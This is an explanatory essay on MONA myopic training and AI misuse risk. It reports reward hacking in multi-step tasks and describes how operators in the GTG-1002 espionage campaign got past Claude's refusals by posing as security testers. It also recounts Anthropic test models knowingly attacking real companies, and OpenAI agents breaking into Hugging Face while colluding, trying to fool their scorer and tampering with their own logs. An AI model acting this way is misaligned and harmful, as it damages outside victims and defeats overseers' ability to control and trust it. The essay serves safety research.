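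MONA does not address cheating within a single step, and in the coding setting agents sometimes wrote programs that returned stored answers. Lindner told Filan that this happened more often with ordinary training than with MONA, but he did not know why. The researchers limited it with the penalty for long programs, which works because programs that store answers tend to be long. Other kinds of one-step cheating may be harder to detect.

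Even multi-step cheating remains possible, because an agent can stumble into it if the preparatory step earns a high immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than an agent that searches for ways to cheat. The overseer can also misjudge where a plan is going. Filan gave an example, which he credited to Richard Ngo, of an AI writing the opening paragraph of a book. The overseer expects the finished book to sell well, doesn't notice that it would be propaganda for AI, and approves the paragraph, so the agent learns to take the first step of a bad plan. Lindner answered more generally that a harmful plan would have to look at least as good to the overseer as an honest one, and that the strategies an agent is likely to find by default will usually look worse. That is plausible for odd behaviour such as blocking a camera, but less so for persuasive writing.

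For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to improve their monitoring before using MONA. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures of some safety property and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They compared ordinary training against an imperfect monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

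### Replication with an imperfect overseer

Little follow-up work has been published. The most direct example is *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), by the independent researcher Nathan Heath. Heath first checked the original result using data the MONA team had released. Ordinary training produced cheating 91.5 percent of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7 percent of the time. MONA produced no cheating and the intended behaviour 99.9 percent of the time. This check confirms the numbers behind the published claim, but it is not an independent full-length training run.

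Heath then replaced the perfect approval with something closer to what a developer might have. He trained one simple model to predict how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict how likely it was to lead to cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. His best agent never cheated in the test, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time.

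It is hard to say how much of this shortfall comes from the imperfect overseer, because Heath's agents also had very little training. The best one trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Most of his results come from a single run, and he warns that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to cheat. His results therefore don't show whether, with more training, a MONA agent would become useful and stay safe or start cheating once it became competent.

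### From two steps to the agents of 2026

It is reasonable to generalize from these experiments that ordinary training can teach a language model to cheat across steps in ways its monitor misses. Gemini 1.5 Flash learned to do this in a two-step task, and a more capable model should find such strategies more easily. The reason MONA prevents them should also still hold, since under MONA later rewards do not reinforce earlier actions, however capable the model is.

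These experiments do not show how often this cheating would arise in ordinary use. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that they worked hard to make it appear with simple training and to make it easy to see. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, expecting ordinary training to teach them to collude. The agents sometimes tried this and earned more when they did, but they settled into the same competitive bidding as under MONA. The researchers blame complications in the training setup and call the test inconclusive.

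The experiments are also a poor guide to how useful MONA would be in long projects. In a two-step task, the overseer judges one intermediate action, and its purpose is obvious. An agent working on a large piece of software may take hundreds of steps, and an overseer would have to judge the value of each one without seeing how it turned out. Camera Dropbox has longer episodes, but its approval came from a strategy that a computer could calculate exactly.

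Developers could make the steps larger. In the same online discussion, the member of the MONA team suggested that a step for a computer-using agent might include about 100 small actions, such as clicks. Larger steps would require fewer judgements from the overseer but would give the agent more room to cheat within each step. Nobody appears to have published a test of this trade-off for a current model on a long task.

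None of these experiments included a person who wanted to cause harm. The overseers wanted good programs, fair loan decisions and one box in the hole, and only the agent's cheating could go wrong, so the results bear only on misalignment. The nearest thing to a bad overseer was the monitor that accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality. In that case, the ordinary agent probably avoided mentioning nationality because of a habit from its earlier training, not a short horizon. To test misuse, researchers would have to give MONA-trained and ordinarily trained versions of the same model to testers posing as criminals, and compare how much each version helped them.

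## How a human user supplies the persistence a myopic AI lacks

A volunteer at a village museum wants to put its paper catalogue online, which she expects to take several months. She uses a fully myopic chatbot, which gives no weight to anything after its current reply. She asks which software a small museum could afford and chooses one of the chatbot's suggestions. She asks what details each record should contain, then asks for a short program to copy the museum's old spreadsheet into the new software. When she runs it, every date before 1900 comes out as 1900, so she pastes a few bad records into the chat and asks for a correction. The second version works, and she moves on to the photographs.

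The volunteer keeps the goal in mind from month to month and splits it into requests. She judges each answer, asks again if it is wrong, and acts on the correct ones. The chatbot only writes replies. If she gives up halfway, it loses nothing it values, so it has no reason of its own to urge her on.

### One long project made of short replies

The chatbot aims each reply at the current request and has no preference about whether the catalogue ever appears. But the volunteer chooses every request with the finished catalogue in mind, so the project as a whole is directed at an outcome months away.

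A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' online summary of MONA compared it to a standard economic model in which each generation maximises only its own welfare, and economists assess the whole from the viewpoint of a planner who adds up the welfare of all generations. A member of the MONA team agreed that the two were related, and hoped there would be little conflict between an agent's "generations" because the overseer is there to make long-term plans possible. In the museum project, each reply corresponds to a generation and the volunteer acts as the planner.

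A myopic chatbot can give the future no weight and still make full use of earlier messages in a conversation. It can also write the plan. Listing ten steps for putting a catalogue online is a single task, and a myopic system can do it well if its training rewarded good plans. The volunteer therefore doesn't have to be good at planning, but she does have to carry out the plan over several months and notice when something has gone wrong.

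### What retrying is worth

Suppose the project has ten steps, all of which have to be right, and the chatbot gets each step right 80 percent of the time. If the volunteer makes one request per step and uses whatever comes back, the project has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, chance of success.

Now suppose she recognises every failure and tries each step up to three times. A step fails only if all three tries fail, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. The project then succeeds with a probability of 0.992¹⁰, or about 92 percent. She needs only about 12 requests on average instead of 10, because most steps work the first time.

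| How the volunteer works | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One try per step | 80% | 11% |
| Up to three tries, and she spots every failure | 99.2% | 92% |
| Up to three tries, and she spots half of the failures | 88.8% | 30% |
| Up to three tries, and she spots every failure, but the chatbot gets one step right only 10% of the time | 99.2% for nine steps, 27.1% for the other | 25% |

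In every row, the chatbot's horizon is one reply. Most of the difference between rows comes from how well the volunteer checks the answers. If she misses half of the failures, each try has a 10 percent chance of producing a wrong answer that she accepts, and most of the benefit of retrying disappears. The last row shows that persistence can't make up for a serious lack of competence in the chatbot, although she might be able to split the hard step into easier ones or do it herself.

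The calculation assumes that a failure on one try doesn't make failure on the next more likely. In practice, a model that misunderstands a request once will often misunderstand it again, so just repeating the request helps less than the table suggests. But the volunteer also sent examples of the bad dates, which should have made her second try more likely to succeed than the first.

Data on real use point in the same direction. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, studied how people used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in November 2025. They compared single requests, which mostly came from businesses' software, with conversations on the company's website, where users can respond to answers and ask for changes. For single requests, the success rate fell from around 60 percent on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45 percent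 on tasks of five hours or more, crossing 50 percent at 3.5 hours. In conversations, it fell much more slowly and would reach 50 percent at about 19 hours if the trend continued. Appel and colleagues suggest that a conversation breaks a complex task into smaller steps and lets the user correct course after each one.

These figures probably exaggerate what the user's corrections achieve. People may avoid bringing Claude tasks they expect to fail. Businesses also choose tasks they can automate, while website users choose tasks that benefit from going back and forth. The 19-hour figure is an extrapolation, and Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded (Anthropic, 2026). On a fixed set of tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, the same model had a 50 percent success rate at about 2 hours. The data also don't concern myopia, since nobody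 claims that Claude is myopic. They only suggest that a person who checks and corrects the same model's work can use it to complete much longer projects.

The person's skill also seems to matter. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that more experienced users attempted higher-value tasks and got successful responses more often. They may succeed more partly because they know which tasks to avoid, but the finding is consistent with the large gap in the table between a volunteer who spots every failure and one who spots half.

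### How much of the loop a program can take over

The volunteer could hand over some of this work to a program. *AI may pursue goals*, an introductory essay on AI risk, points out that a good planning tool is easy to turn into an agent by telling it to keep proposing actions that make some goal more likely and to carry them out. A short program could ask the chatbot for the next step, run the code it returns, send back any error messages and stop when the catalogue is complete. Each reply would still be myopic, but the program would store the goal and retry failed steps, so the volunteer would only have to choose the goal and start the program.

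A MONA agent might need even less help. Farquhar and colleagues note that myopically trained agents can still behave in ways that work over long periods, just as a model trained to predict the next piece of text can write a coherent paragraph. An overseer will also tend to approve of checking and retrying, because they are useful. A MONA agent could learn from that approval to keep at a task for hours without giving any weight to whether the task gets finished.

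With a simple myopic chatbot, a harmful user has to run the whole loop, but with a MONA agent he might only have to state the goal. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a paper on tracking the use of AI agents, explains that when a user has to guide an AI, the user's own expertise limits the result. More capable agents could remove much of this limit and make severely harmful activities far more accessible to untrained people. Myopia preserves the limit only if somebody still has to check the work.

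Keeping an AI's steps small protects less against a harmful user than against the AI's own plans. Farquhar and colleagues observe that chaining many small steps increases their potential impact. MONA removes the agent's incentive to chain steps into a plan that its overseer doesn't understand. But a user can chain the steps themselves by using the answer from one conversation in the next.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and overseeing

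A person who wants to cause harm with a myopic AI might prompt a trained model, fine-tune one whose weights are public, or act as the overseer who trains it. These options give the person very different amounts of control.

Someone who only prompts a finished model, as the extortionist did in the hospital case, can't change how the developers trained it, so he has to get past any refusals they taught it. If the model runs on the company's computers, the company can also watch how he uses it and close his account. He has to supply the intention and at least some of the persistence himself.

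A model's *weights* are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. If a developer publishes them, other people can run the model on their own computers and continue its training, which is called *fine-tuning*. Whoever does the fine-tuning decides what earns reward. They can train the model to answer requests it used to refuse, and also to pursue results further into the future, which would undo the myopia. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises this problem for a different design, Scientist AI, which only estimates how probable the answers to questions are and has no persistent goals. Even this system could acquire the properties of an agent if someone deliberately modified it.

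A truly myopic model would have no reason to resist retraining, because its objective gives no weight to its later behaviour. This would help developers correct the model, but it would also help a criminal who has downloaded the model to retrain it.

Acting as the overseer gives a person the most control. The overseer could be a government or a criminal group that trains its own system, or someone inside an AI company with influence over what its models learn. MONA would then teach the agent plans that the overseer expects to serve their own purposes. Farquhar and colleagues do not make this argument, but it seems to follow from their objective. The approval term, rᴬ, reflects how much the overseer expects an action to improve future prospects, but the formula doesn't specify what counts as an improvement, so the overseer decides. Theorem 3.1 would hold for a malicious overseer too, because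 it requires only that approval doesn't depend on what happens later.

In the three-step example, an honest overseer gives no approval for disabling the check, so the agent does the honest work, which earns 1. If the overseer is instead embezzling from his employer and wants the check on the company's accounts disabled, he can give disabling it an approval of 2, and the agent will disable it. The company then loses its safeguard even though MONA has worked as designed and the agent has no scheme of its own.

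Farquhar and colleagues come close to saying this in their online summary, where they write that because a human designs the reward, the rewarded actions are guaranteed to be ones the human predicted would be valuable. Lindner told Filan (2025) that the feedback rewards plans that are "good according to the human". Both statements would be true even if the human were a criminal. A member of the MONA team mentioned that an agent's successive steps might conflict if the overseer was "bad enough", but he seems to have meant an overseer with poor judgement. It would be unfair to call this a flaw in MONA, which is supposed to stop agents from doing things their overseers don't want.

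Other accounts of alignment are relative in a similar way. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano told Filan (2021) that an AI is *intent aligned* if it is trying to do what you want it to do. This definition fits an AI that faithfully helps a malicious user, though Christiano clearly didn't have that case in mind, since his standard example of misalignment is an AI that works against humanity as a whole. An essay on the website Arbital groups agents that seek their user's approval with two related designs because all three serve their users' short-term preferences, which can be harmful.

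MONA's limitations would also apply to a malicious overseer. The agent learns only plans that make sense to him, so if he knows little about a subject, he will approve many useless steps. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent could come up with a new strategy and explain why it would work, and that it could act at a speed and scale that people can't. The agent is therefore limited to plans the overseer can understand, which may go considerably beyond what he could have thought of himself.

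### Where refusal comes from

Suppose the hospital assistant earns 1 for a useful answer and 0 for a refusal. The extortionist asks where an intruder could get in, and a week later he locks the patient records. A far-sighted assistant whose goals included patients' welfare would have a reason to refuse. Foresight alone would not be enough, because an assistant whose only goal was high ratings over the coming year might have no reason to protect the hospital. A myopic assistant gives the locked records no weight, so it answers.

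In most misuse, the user supplies the persistence that a myopic AI lacks. The user has to act on the AI's answer, so the harm usually comes after the conversation ends.

The developer can use approval to give the myopic assistant a reason to refuse. If the approval for answering the extortionist is −5, answering is worth 1 − 5 = −4 and refusing is still worth 0, so the assistant refuses. The developer has considered what an extortionist would do with the answer and set an immediate penalty for giving it, so the assistant doesn't have to foresee the attack or value the hospitals' safety. The penalty discourages a harmful first step in a long plan by the same method MONA uses to encourage useful ones.

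Farquhar and colleagues list several sources of approval that don't require a person to score every reply, including hand-written reward rules, models of human preferences, and AI systems that judge each step against written principles. Any of these could teach a myopic system to refuse. The system might even come to value refusing for its own sake, like the honest model Carlsmith describes, but that value would still have come from training.

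An assistant that has simply learned not to give a certain kind of answer might be harder to talk out of refusing than one that refuses because it predicts harm. A clever user can try to convince the second assistant that no harm will follow this time, but that argument has less bearing on a refusal that doesn't depend on a prediction.

But an assistant trained to refuse harmful requests will refuse only the kinds its training taught it to recognise. If the developers failed to foresee a type of harm, a myopic assistant has no concern for the outcome that could lead it to refuse anyway. A far-sighted assistant that cared about people might recognise the danger itself, but developers would then have to trust its long-term aims, which is the risk myopia is meant to avoid.

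The approval also depends on what the developer can tell from the request. The hospital administrator and the extortionist asked the same question, so a developer who foresees what an extortionist would do with the answer still can't tell which of them is asking. A system that judges each request separately may miss the purpose of a larger project, so developers need to look for patterns across requests too.

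Refusals mainly restrict people who prompt a finished model. Someone who fine-tunes it can reward it for answering until it stops refusing, and a malicious overseer would never teach it to refuse. This is a problem for far-sighted models too. A far-sighted model that cared about people might try to resist, but developers don't want models that resist retraining.

### The careless user

The same loop can cause harm when nobody intends any. If the museum volunteer misses half of the chatbot's failures, there is about a 69 percent chance that she acts on at least one wrong answer over the ten steps. The result might be some incorrect dates in the catalogue, but if a pharmacist used the same method to convert dosing tables, patients could receive the wrong doses. The user's persistence makes the problem worse, because later steps build on the wrong answer and each one is another chance to make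 a mistake.

Checking each answer doesn't help if the user doesn't ask the right question. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, a thought experiment, someone asks a future language model to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works perfectly, and he shares it online. He never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but it doesn't mention the danger without being asked.

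The user in this story has good intentions and makes only one request for the design, and the answer is correct. A myopic model would give the same answer, since it gives no weight to what people do with the design later. It would warn the user, or refuse, only if the developer's approval favored doing so. The developer could reward answers that mention serious dangers the user didn't ask about, or reward the model for checking that the user understands the consequences before it helps. This would work for familiar dangers, but if a design is new, the approver, like the user, may not think of the bomb.

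Agents that act on a user's behalf leave the user less time to notice an error. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* gives the example of a user who tells an assistant to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. OpenAI says several parties could have prevented this. A longer horizon might not have helped, because a far-sighted assistant that misunderstood the request would have bought the ticket too. Asking the user to confirm any large purchase would have prevented the loss in either case.

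## Who supplied the intent in recorded misuse and accidents

Four cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough public detail to show how people and AI systems divided the work: an espionage campaign, a laboratory trial with novices, and two sets of break-ins that AI models carried out while companies were testing the models. The cases are not a representative sample. AI companies supplied much of the evidence, and they can only report what they noticed about their own models.

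### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found that someone was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

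The human operators set the goal, chose the targets and built a software framework around Claude. The framework recorded how far each attack had got, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results of many sessions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people supplied 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. The operators stepped in mainly to approve the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials, and the choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and an operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and an operator for five to twenty minutes. In these examples, an operator worked roughly one minute for every 20 to 30 minutes of Claude's work.

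These figures probably understate the human share of the whole operation. Anthropic inferred them from the pace and volume of requests, and it could see only what the group did with Claude, not the work of choosing targets, building the framework or using the stolen information. Anthropic also found signs that the group handed its access to other teams for longer operations.

Persistence came partly from people and partly from software. The museum volunteer had to remember her project from month to month, but here the framework kept track of the work, so Claude could resume it across sessions that spanned several days. The operators still had to check the results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. People had directed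 the operation throughout an earlier campaign, which Anthropic identified in June 2025. The difference may reflect better models, more skilled attackers or both.

The operators got past Claude's training to refuse by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also split the campaign into small tasks that each looked ordinary. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude had any aim of its own in the campaign.

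A myopic version of Claude would very probably have done the same work, because each task had its own immediate goal and the framework linked the tasks together. If myopic training had made Claude worse at long unsupervised stretches, the operators would have had to step in more often, slowing them down. A far-sighted model that cared about the victims would have had a reason to refuse, but the operators hid the information it would have needed. The campaign ended because Anthropic noticed a sustained pattern of suspicious use, investigated for ten days and banned the accounts.

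Anthropic has tracked other groups besides GTG-1002. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware and the groups that use it, lists the company's September 2026 report on misuse under 37 labels of the same kind. That number suggests that misuse is widespread, but it doesn't show how each group divided the work with an AI.

### What an AI adds in a biology laboratory

Claude did most of the work in GTG-1002's campaign, but that doesn't show that the campaign would have failed without it. The group had plenty of resources and relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, so it could presumably have attacked some of the same targets without Claude. Claude clearly made the group faster, since at the campaign's peak Claude sent thousands of requests, often several per second. But nobody can observe the campaign that the group would have run without Claude, so how much Claude added to the group's capabilities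 is unknown.

A randomised trial can measure uplift because it includes people who work without the AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks in synthetic biology, a field whose skills can be used for both medicine and weapons. Some could use mid-2025 large language models, while others had only the internet. The researchers registered their design in advance and fixed their statistical analysis before they learned which group each result came from. Independent adjudicators judged the outcomes.

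On the main measure, 5.2 percent of participants with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. These percentages match 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76, so two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical single task by an estimated 1.4, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced that chance by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

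The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm, because more than 90 percent of both groups failed, so the main measure could detect only a large effect. It does show that an AI's knowledge of biology doesn't turn an untrained person into a competent laboratory worker. Models of the time already outperformed experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, but those tests don't measure hands-on skill or a novice's ability to get the right advice from a model and apply it over a long project. The results are specific to mid-2025 models, and later ones may help more.

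In the trial, the researchers set the goal, the participants supplied the persistence and did the physical work, and the AI gave advice. Making the AI myopic would have changed none of this. The trial does help in judging how much misuse risk myopia leaves in place, because that risk depends partly on uplift. Where the hard part is physical skill, the remaining risk may be smaller than the written tests suggest. The trial is a poor guide to the risk from hacking, where an agent can do much of the work itself and the user's lack of skill matters less.

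### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had broken into three real organisations. The models were doing *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden data. They were told in their prompts that everything was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environments. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems. It had given the models safety training but had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that it uses for its public products.

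Three different models were involved:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the runs. The fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and when the model had trouble reaching the fictional one, it attacked the real one. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems ran the software in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
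- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four runs and carried on. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the software would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The research model worked out that the system it had entered was unrelated to the exercise and stopped. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that the newest model behaved best, but notes that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

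Anthropic and Irregular set the goal of finding the flag and accidentally gave the models internet access. The models pursued that goal persistently and competently, and they chose the real targets themselves. Anthropic says it found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

That seems fair for Mythos 5 and the research model, which caused most of their damage while they believed that nothing was real. In Shah and colleagues' terms, that damage was a mistake. Opus 4.7 is harder to excuse. Anthropic says that in the runs where the model recognised a real system and continued, it assumed the system was part of the challenge. But Anthropic's own description attributes this reasoning to only two of the four runs. In the other two, the model seems to have known that the company was real and attacked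 it anyway, which looks like misalignment even if its only aim was to finish the exercise. Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR when it published its account.

An episode cut-off would have changed nothing, because the flag was a reward within the episode. A per-step cut-off might have affected Mythos 5. To publish its software, the model needed an account, which required an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number, failed, and eventually found an email provider that didn't ask for one. Each step was useful only as preparation for a later one, so under MONA it would have depended on the overseer's approval. An overseer might well object to a model raising money for a simulated exercise, but might also reward its resourcefulness. Opus 4.7 and the research model attacked more directly, so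 a per-step cut-off would probably have restrained them less.

Simpler measures would have been more dependable. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly stated which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. It also says that checking the connections before the tests, or monitoring the runs live, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, and that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour.

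### The Hugging Face breach

Also in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet.

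For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. About 95 percent of those 700 ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

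Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it. Some thought Hugging Face might hold clues.

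METR concluded that interest in the scorer was the main motive for the attack, ahead of stealing answers. It had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The tools found that 97 were interested in the scorer, and judged this the primary motive for about 60 percent, compared with roughly 30 percent for finding solutions or other agents' work. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and its AI tools made other errors during the investigation. The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how they got the flag, so they could have submitted it and passed, and the break-in at Hugging Face did not raise their score.

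OpenAI gave each agent the goal of passing its test, but the agents themselves decided to attack Hugging Face. The group's projects could also outlast any one agent's run. An agent that was running out of time passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the new agent went on to coordinate work among hundreds of others.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did so. This was misalignment rather than a mistake, because the agents knew what they were doing. It required no malicious user and, at least at the start, no aim beyond passing the test.

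The agents also tried to deceive the automated scorer. At least 20 percent of those METR studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent managed it in small trials. METR found very little reasoning about hiding from people. It described the agents' attempts to get around security checks as "fairly myopic" because they mostly dealt with whatever blocked the next move. Carlsmith's warning that a model can fake good behaviour to get reward within the episode seems to apply here.

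### Which kind of myopia would have helped

Most of these decisions could have come from agents that cared only about their own episodes, because the agents expected the attack to help them pass a test they were still taking. The exception is a set of experiments in which agents risked their own results to help others. Some agents that were about to finish set up scripts to report on the scorer after they submitted their answers, when the information could no longer help them. One described this in its reasoning as altruistic. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began pursuing whatever might help the group.

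A strictly myopic agent would have had no reason of its own to do this. But some of the volunteers believed they had already ruined their chances by seeing the flag too early, so they had little to lose by helping. A myopic agent in that position would have been indifferent, and might still have followed another agent's request. Many agents also ran for days, long enough for a favour to be repaid before their own episode ended.

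Smaller steps would have done little by themselves, because the agents already acted through individual commands and the attack emerged from very long sequences of them. Smaller steps help when something reviews each one. OpenAI tested an automatic reviewer on some of the runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, but such a reviewer would help with a far-sighted agent too. Shorter runs would probably have helped more, since the agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. But OpenAI had given them long runs to measure the most they could do.

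Approval that doesn't depend on outcomes looks more promising, because OpenAI traces part of the problem to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI's later reviews found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. Serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data, also increased.

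This is close to the problem MONA is meant to solve. Under MONA, the break-in would have had to earn approval in its own right, and an overseer who understood it would presumably have refused it. The model might then have reached the test with a weaker habit of breaking out of its environment.

This is uncertain, partly because nobody appears to have tested MONA on runs that last for days. An agent that came across the original program by accident could still learn to copy it. The overseer would also have to recognise improper probing among thousands of ordinary actions, and OpenAI says the line is hard to draw because developers often want agents to find shortcuts. Some of the behaviour began innocently, with agents leaving notes as a form of memory, which an overseer might reasonably have approved. The evidence about training comes from OpenAI's review of its own model, since METR's investigation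 did not cover how the behaviour arose.

Other remedies did not involve the agents' horizon. OpenAI could have removed the impossible tasks, given the agents an acceptable way to give up, or isolated them better. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software from its public products cut the tendency to compromise outside systems more than 100-fold.

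OpenAI also expects attackers to assemble groups of agents like these on purpose. A person would then choose the target, and anyone with the weights could train away any restraint the model had learned from the developer's approval.

### The answers case by case

| Case | Who set the goal | Who kept it going | What the AI contributed | Would myopia have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
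| GTG-1002 campaign, 2025 | The human operators | The operators' software and Claude, with human approval at key points | An estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work | Very unlikely, though it might have slowed the operators |
| Biology trial, published 2026 | The researchers | The participants | Advice, with no clear advantage over the internet alone | No |
| Anthropic's test incidents, 2026 | Anthropic and Irregular set the exercise, and the models chose the real targets | The models | The break-ins themselves | Per-step approval might have restrained Mythos 5, with less effect on the other two models |
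| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | OpenAI set the test, and the agents chose to attack Hugging Face | The agents, who also passed work to one another | The break-in and its coordination | Smaller steps alone would have done little, but outcome-independent approval in training might have helped |

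## Ways myopia can raise or lower misuse risk

A myopic AI would probably have given the hospital extortionist and the GTG-1002 operators much the same help as an ordinary one. But myopia could still affect misuse indirectly. It might raise the risk by making AI more dependable for criminals, or by encouraging developers to release powerful models more widely. It might also lower the risk by making an AI worse at long plans and stopping it from working for months towards a goal someone else gave it.

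### The alignment and misuse dilemma

An AI that does what its user wants is more useful to everyone, including people who want to cause harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that this creates a dilemma for AGI, by which they mean AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people. They assume that such a system could overpower humanity if it tried. A misaligned AGI may do so for its own ends, because power is useful for almost any goal, and the people who control an aligned one can tell it to do so for theirs.

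The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that a completely aligned AGI tries, by definition, to do whatever its operators want. A group with a near-monopoly on such systems could have far more power than any present technology gives anyone. A misaligned AGI would be much harder to misuse in this way, since people can't carry out a long plan with a system they don't control.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think an argument from definitions is too quick. An AI is always aligned to some group, and misuse harms people outside that group, so there would be nobody to misuse it against if the group included everyone whose interests matter. They also distinguish a *statically* aligned AI, which shares its operators' current goals, from a *dynamically* aligned one, which keeps sharing their goals as they change. Dynamic alignment allows more elaborate misuse, because a statically aligned AI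 might stop cooperating if a criminal changed his plan.

They also suggest research that might make an AI takeover less likely without making misuse more likely. One topic is *closed-ended goals*, such as having fun tonight, as opposed to open-ended ones, such as maximising pleasure. An AI with a closed-ended goal may have less use for unlimited power. A myopic goal is closed-ended in time because it ends with the step or episode.

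The techniques developers rely on today look worse. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the kind they prefer. *Constitutional AI* gets the comparisons from a language model instead. Developers use both to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model with too little training in helpfulness and honesty would be much less dangerous, even without harmlessness training. Users also keep finding prompts that get round the harmlessness training, and a small amount of fine-tuning can remove it.

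The same techniques let whoever controls a model's training give it harmful goals. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential techniques probably raise the chance of a misuse catastrophe with AGI, though they call the matter speculative and don't propose giving up on alignment. They argue from how the techniques work and don't measure how much more harm people do with better-aligned models.

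### Comparing with the right alternative

Inchul Yum went further in 2024, arguing that progress on alignment is likely to make the world less safe overall because it makes AI easier for malicious people to control. He mainly criticized a claim by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that agents built around language models reduce the risk of losing control of AGI. Yum accepted that such agents are easier to align, but argued that this also makes them easier to misuse.

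In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini objects to how Yum weighs the outcomes of aligned language models. Yum lists good ones, such as better cancer detection, and bad ones, such as AI-based cyberattacks, and judges that the bad outweigh the good. Kirk-Giannini replies that most of these would happen anyway as the underlying technology improved, so Yum should estimate how much an alignment strategy changes each outcome, compared with letting AI research continue without it. The list must also include a misalignment catastrophe, which Yum leaves out even though preventing one is the main reason for the strategy.

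Yum suggests that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly, as when translation software mangles a name. Kirk-Giannini answers that such examples won't reassure people who fear a misalignment catastrophe, because they are worried about advanced systems that do unintended things competently. He agrees that malicious use is a serious risk and that there may be difficult trade-offs.

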